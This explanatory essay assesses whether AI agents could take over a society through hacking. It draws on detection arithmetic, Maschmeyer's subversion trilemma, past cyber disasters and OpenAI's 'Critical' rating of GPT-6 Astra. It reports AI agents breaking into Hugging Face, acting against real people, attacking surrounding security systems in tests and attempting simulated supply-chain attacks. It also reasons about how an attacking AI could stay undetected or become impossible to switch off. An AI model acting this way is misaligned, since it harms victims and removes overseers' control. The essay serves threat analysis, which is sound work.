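An AI that attacks many organisations has to avoid discovery in each of them. Suppose it breaks into 1,000 organisations, and each independently has a 1% chance of noticing. The probability that none notices is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and on average ten would notice. Even with 69 targets, the chance that at least one notices is about one half. To have an even chance of staying hidden from all 1,000, the AI would have to reduce the risk at each target to about 0.07%.

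Independence is a strong assumption. If all 1,000 organisations relied on the same monitoring software and it had a single 1% chance of catching the method, the chance that none noticed would be 99%. Real organisations are somewhere between these two extremes, since many buy the same products but have different staff and habits.

A large secret campaign would therefore probably trigger some alarms, but an alarm at one organisation might not stop the attack at the others. If an attacker has broken into 1,000 organisations, and ten of them clean their own machines and tell nobody, the attacker still has access to the other 990. Victims may also mistake the break-in for ordinary crime. Hugging Face did not know at first that its intruders were OpenAI's agents.

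If an attack takes two days and the first victim needs a week to investigate and warn others, the warning comes too late to prevent the break-ins, but it may still come in time to undo them. Defenders lose that chance only if the attacker has used the delay to do something irreversible, such as moving to computers that nobody can switch off.

An attacker discovered at one organisation can also lose far more than that one foothold. If the AI used the same flaw or left the same traces everywhere, a single good report could help the other 999 organisations find it. It could avoid this by using a different method for each target, but that would take more work and create more chances for mistakes. The volume of agents' activity can also expose them. AISI discovered that its agents had acted against real people after its security team noticed unusual data transfers.

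### Speed, intensity and control

Human hackers face a related problem. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article in the journal *International Security*, argues that cyber operations resemble subversion, the older practice of secretly infiltrating an opponent's institutions. A spy and a hacker both work through a system that belongs to someone else, and both usually fail if the owner discovers them. This is cheaper and less risky than war, but it forces a trade-off between three things:

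- **Speed** is the time from the start of the operation to its effect.
- **Intensity** combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- **Control** covers both the system the attacker has entered and the effects the attacker produces through it.

Maschmeyer argues that an attacker can maximise at most two of speed, scale and control at once, and that doing so usually means giving up much of the third. Suppose a hostile state wants to shut down 100 water companies. If it hurries, it will understand their systems less well and make more mistakes. Attacking more companies increases the chance that one will discover it, and studying each system closely enough to avoid unwanted damage may take years. Maschmeyer tested the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, including five major disruptive operations, and concluded that the evidence supported it.

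AI seems most likely to relax the limit on speed. If a human team needs three months to study each water company, it would need 25 years to study 100 of them in turn. A hundred groups of agents could do it in three months, and could be just as careful with each target. This would remove much of the trade-off between speed and scale that comes from a shortage of skilled people.

The agents could still be discovered. If they broke into 100 companies and each independently had a 1% chance of noticing them, the chance that at least one would notice would be 63%. AI could reduce that 1%, but defenders can also use AI to watch for intruders, so it is hard to say whether the risk will rise or fall. The agents documented in 2026 were often conspicuous.

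Control may be the hardest to improve. Maschmeyer's example is the Morris worm of 1988, which its creator meant to map the internet harmlessly, but it spread too fast and disrupted much of the network. OpenAI's agents also accidentally crashed one of the company's internal services. Agents can practise on copies of ordinary software, but nobody can give them an exact copy of a national power grid and the people who run it. Coordinating hundreds of agents also adds new ways to lose control. ARTEX agents, for example, apparently overwrote one another's work.

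Maschmeyer's critics think he underestimates what hackers can do. Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, maintaining that cyber operations become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If he is right, a takeover would be among their least effective uses. Maschmeyer (2023) went further in *A new and better quiet option?*, concluding that of three strategies of subversion (manipulation, erosion and overthrow), cyber operations can achieve only erosion, the gradual weakening of an opponent.

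This is a good reason to doubt that hacking alone could overthrow a government, but a weaker objection to Karnofsky's scenario, in which hacking is one method among several. An AI might need secrecy only until it had enough computers, money and human allies to continue openly. After that, the contest would no longer be subversion, and Maschmeyer's theory would be of little help in predicting who would win.

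### Stuxnet, NotPetya and CrowdStrike

The best-known cyber disasters caused far more damage than any known attack by AI agents, yet they gave nobody control of a society.

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It is the classic proof that malicious software can break machinery at a closely guarded industrial site. But it spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus firm found it, as Maschmeyer recounts. Damaging the centrifuges did not give its creators control over Iran's decisions, and Iran continued to enrich uranium.

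NotPetya was faster and much less controlled. In June 2017 attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The United States and Britain identified the attackers as the Russian military. NotPetya made computers unusable in Ukraine and then around the world, including those of the shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The attackers gained no authority over the companies they hit, and some of the victims were Russian.

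In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, by Microsoft's estimate. The disruption was still worldwide. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

In all three cases, breaking computers fell far short of governing the people who depended on them. Victims kept their legal authority, their staff and usually enough backups to rebuild. They also had outside help, because most of the world's computers still worked.

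But these cases may be a poor guide to what an AI could do, because nobody involved was trying to take over a society. Stuxnet's creators wanted to slow down one nuclear programme, and CrowdStrike wanted to protect its customers. States also have reasons to hold back, such as fear of retaliation, that an AI might not share. Human attackers also have a limited number of people to exploit a successful attack. An AI with enough computing power could assign agents to thousands of victims at once and keep attacking while staff tried to repair their systems.

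The CrowdStrike case is the most worrying in this respect, because one supplier could change software on millions of machines within minutes. An attacker with the same access could have installed malicious software that ran quietly instead of crashing the computers. The attacker would then have controlled many machines, though not the organisations that owned them.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

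In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The word can sound like a warning that the model could take over, but OpenAI defines it more narrowly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find zero-days and write working exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
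- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI is concerned that one person or group could use such a model to cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. Its framework covers "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could suffer a disaster on that scale without permanently losing control of their society.

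On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first said that it could not rule out the Critical level. Less than four weeks later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen the software flaws used in that benchmark during training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and during this test Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox when the browser opened a file, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

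This is strong evidence of skill at exploitation, but it doesn't fully meet the first condition. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and *Path to Astra* doesn't describe any attack on industrial or military equipment. OpenAI may have had other evidence that it did not publish. It also had reasons not to exaggerate, since the designation delayed the release and required stricter safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring increased computing costs by about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

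Independent evidence for the second condition came three months later, when two Astra models, given only an objective, solved Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. In remarks quoted by Mathur, AISI noted that attackers would still have to get initial access and avoid or outpace a security team.

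The designation doesn't cover several abilities that would matter more in a takeover. The framework has a separate category for models that can survive, copy themselves, resist shutdown and acquire resources. In the 2025 version this is only a "research category", which means OpenAI studies the risk but has not set thresholds for it. Another covers carrying out long attacks without human direction, and deceiving people where necessary. A model could reach Critical in cybersecurity and still be poor at the abilities in both categories.

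It also doesn't establish what the model tends to do. OpenAI gave Astra some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left it an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Astra did not attempt this, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests. This is encouraging, but the test copied a known incident, and outside testers later saw Astra attempt simulated supply-chain attacks.

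### Rival AIs and slow adoption

Some people expect other AIs to prevent a takeover, because if many companies and governments have strong models, one that misbehaves will face opponents with similar abilities. Cold Takes replies that this gives no protection if the AIs cooperate against people. The Hugging Face attack is only limited evidence for this. Hundreds of agents worked together, but they all came from OpenAI, which had trained most of them to collaborate. It is unknown whether models from rival developers would cooperate if their users gave them opposing goals.

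In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more broadly that capability is different from power, and that people can decide how much power to give an AI. They expect slow adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous, because organisations will demand evidence of reliability before handing over important decisions. An AI would then have little authority to abuse, however good it was at writing software.

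Hacking partly avoids this obstacle, because an intruder gains access without permission. Adoption may also depend more on the most careless organisations than on the most careful. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI updated its chatbot Grok in July 2025, and Grok then praised Hitler in public, but people were soon using it as before. OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026 after its agents had repeatedly shown signs of trouble.

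These replies are stronger for money and computing power than for weapons or government. A careless company can give an AI thousands of servers but not command of an army. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore remains a serious objection to the last step of a takeover, at least while people hold the important offices and can refuse orders from a computer. The objection would weaken if governments came to rely on AI so heavily that their staff could no longer check its work or do without it.

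The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was also cautious. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it, but that they were improving in relevant areas. The report came out in February, before Mythos Preview completed a simulated intrusion and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its account of what AI can do on a network is out of date. The later cases give much less reason to revise its judgement about permanent loss of control, because in each, people eventually cut off the agents or the agents stopped.
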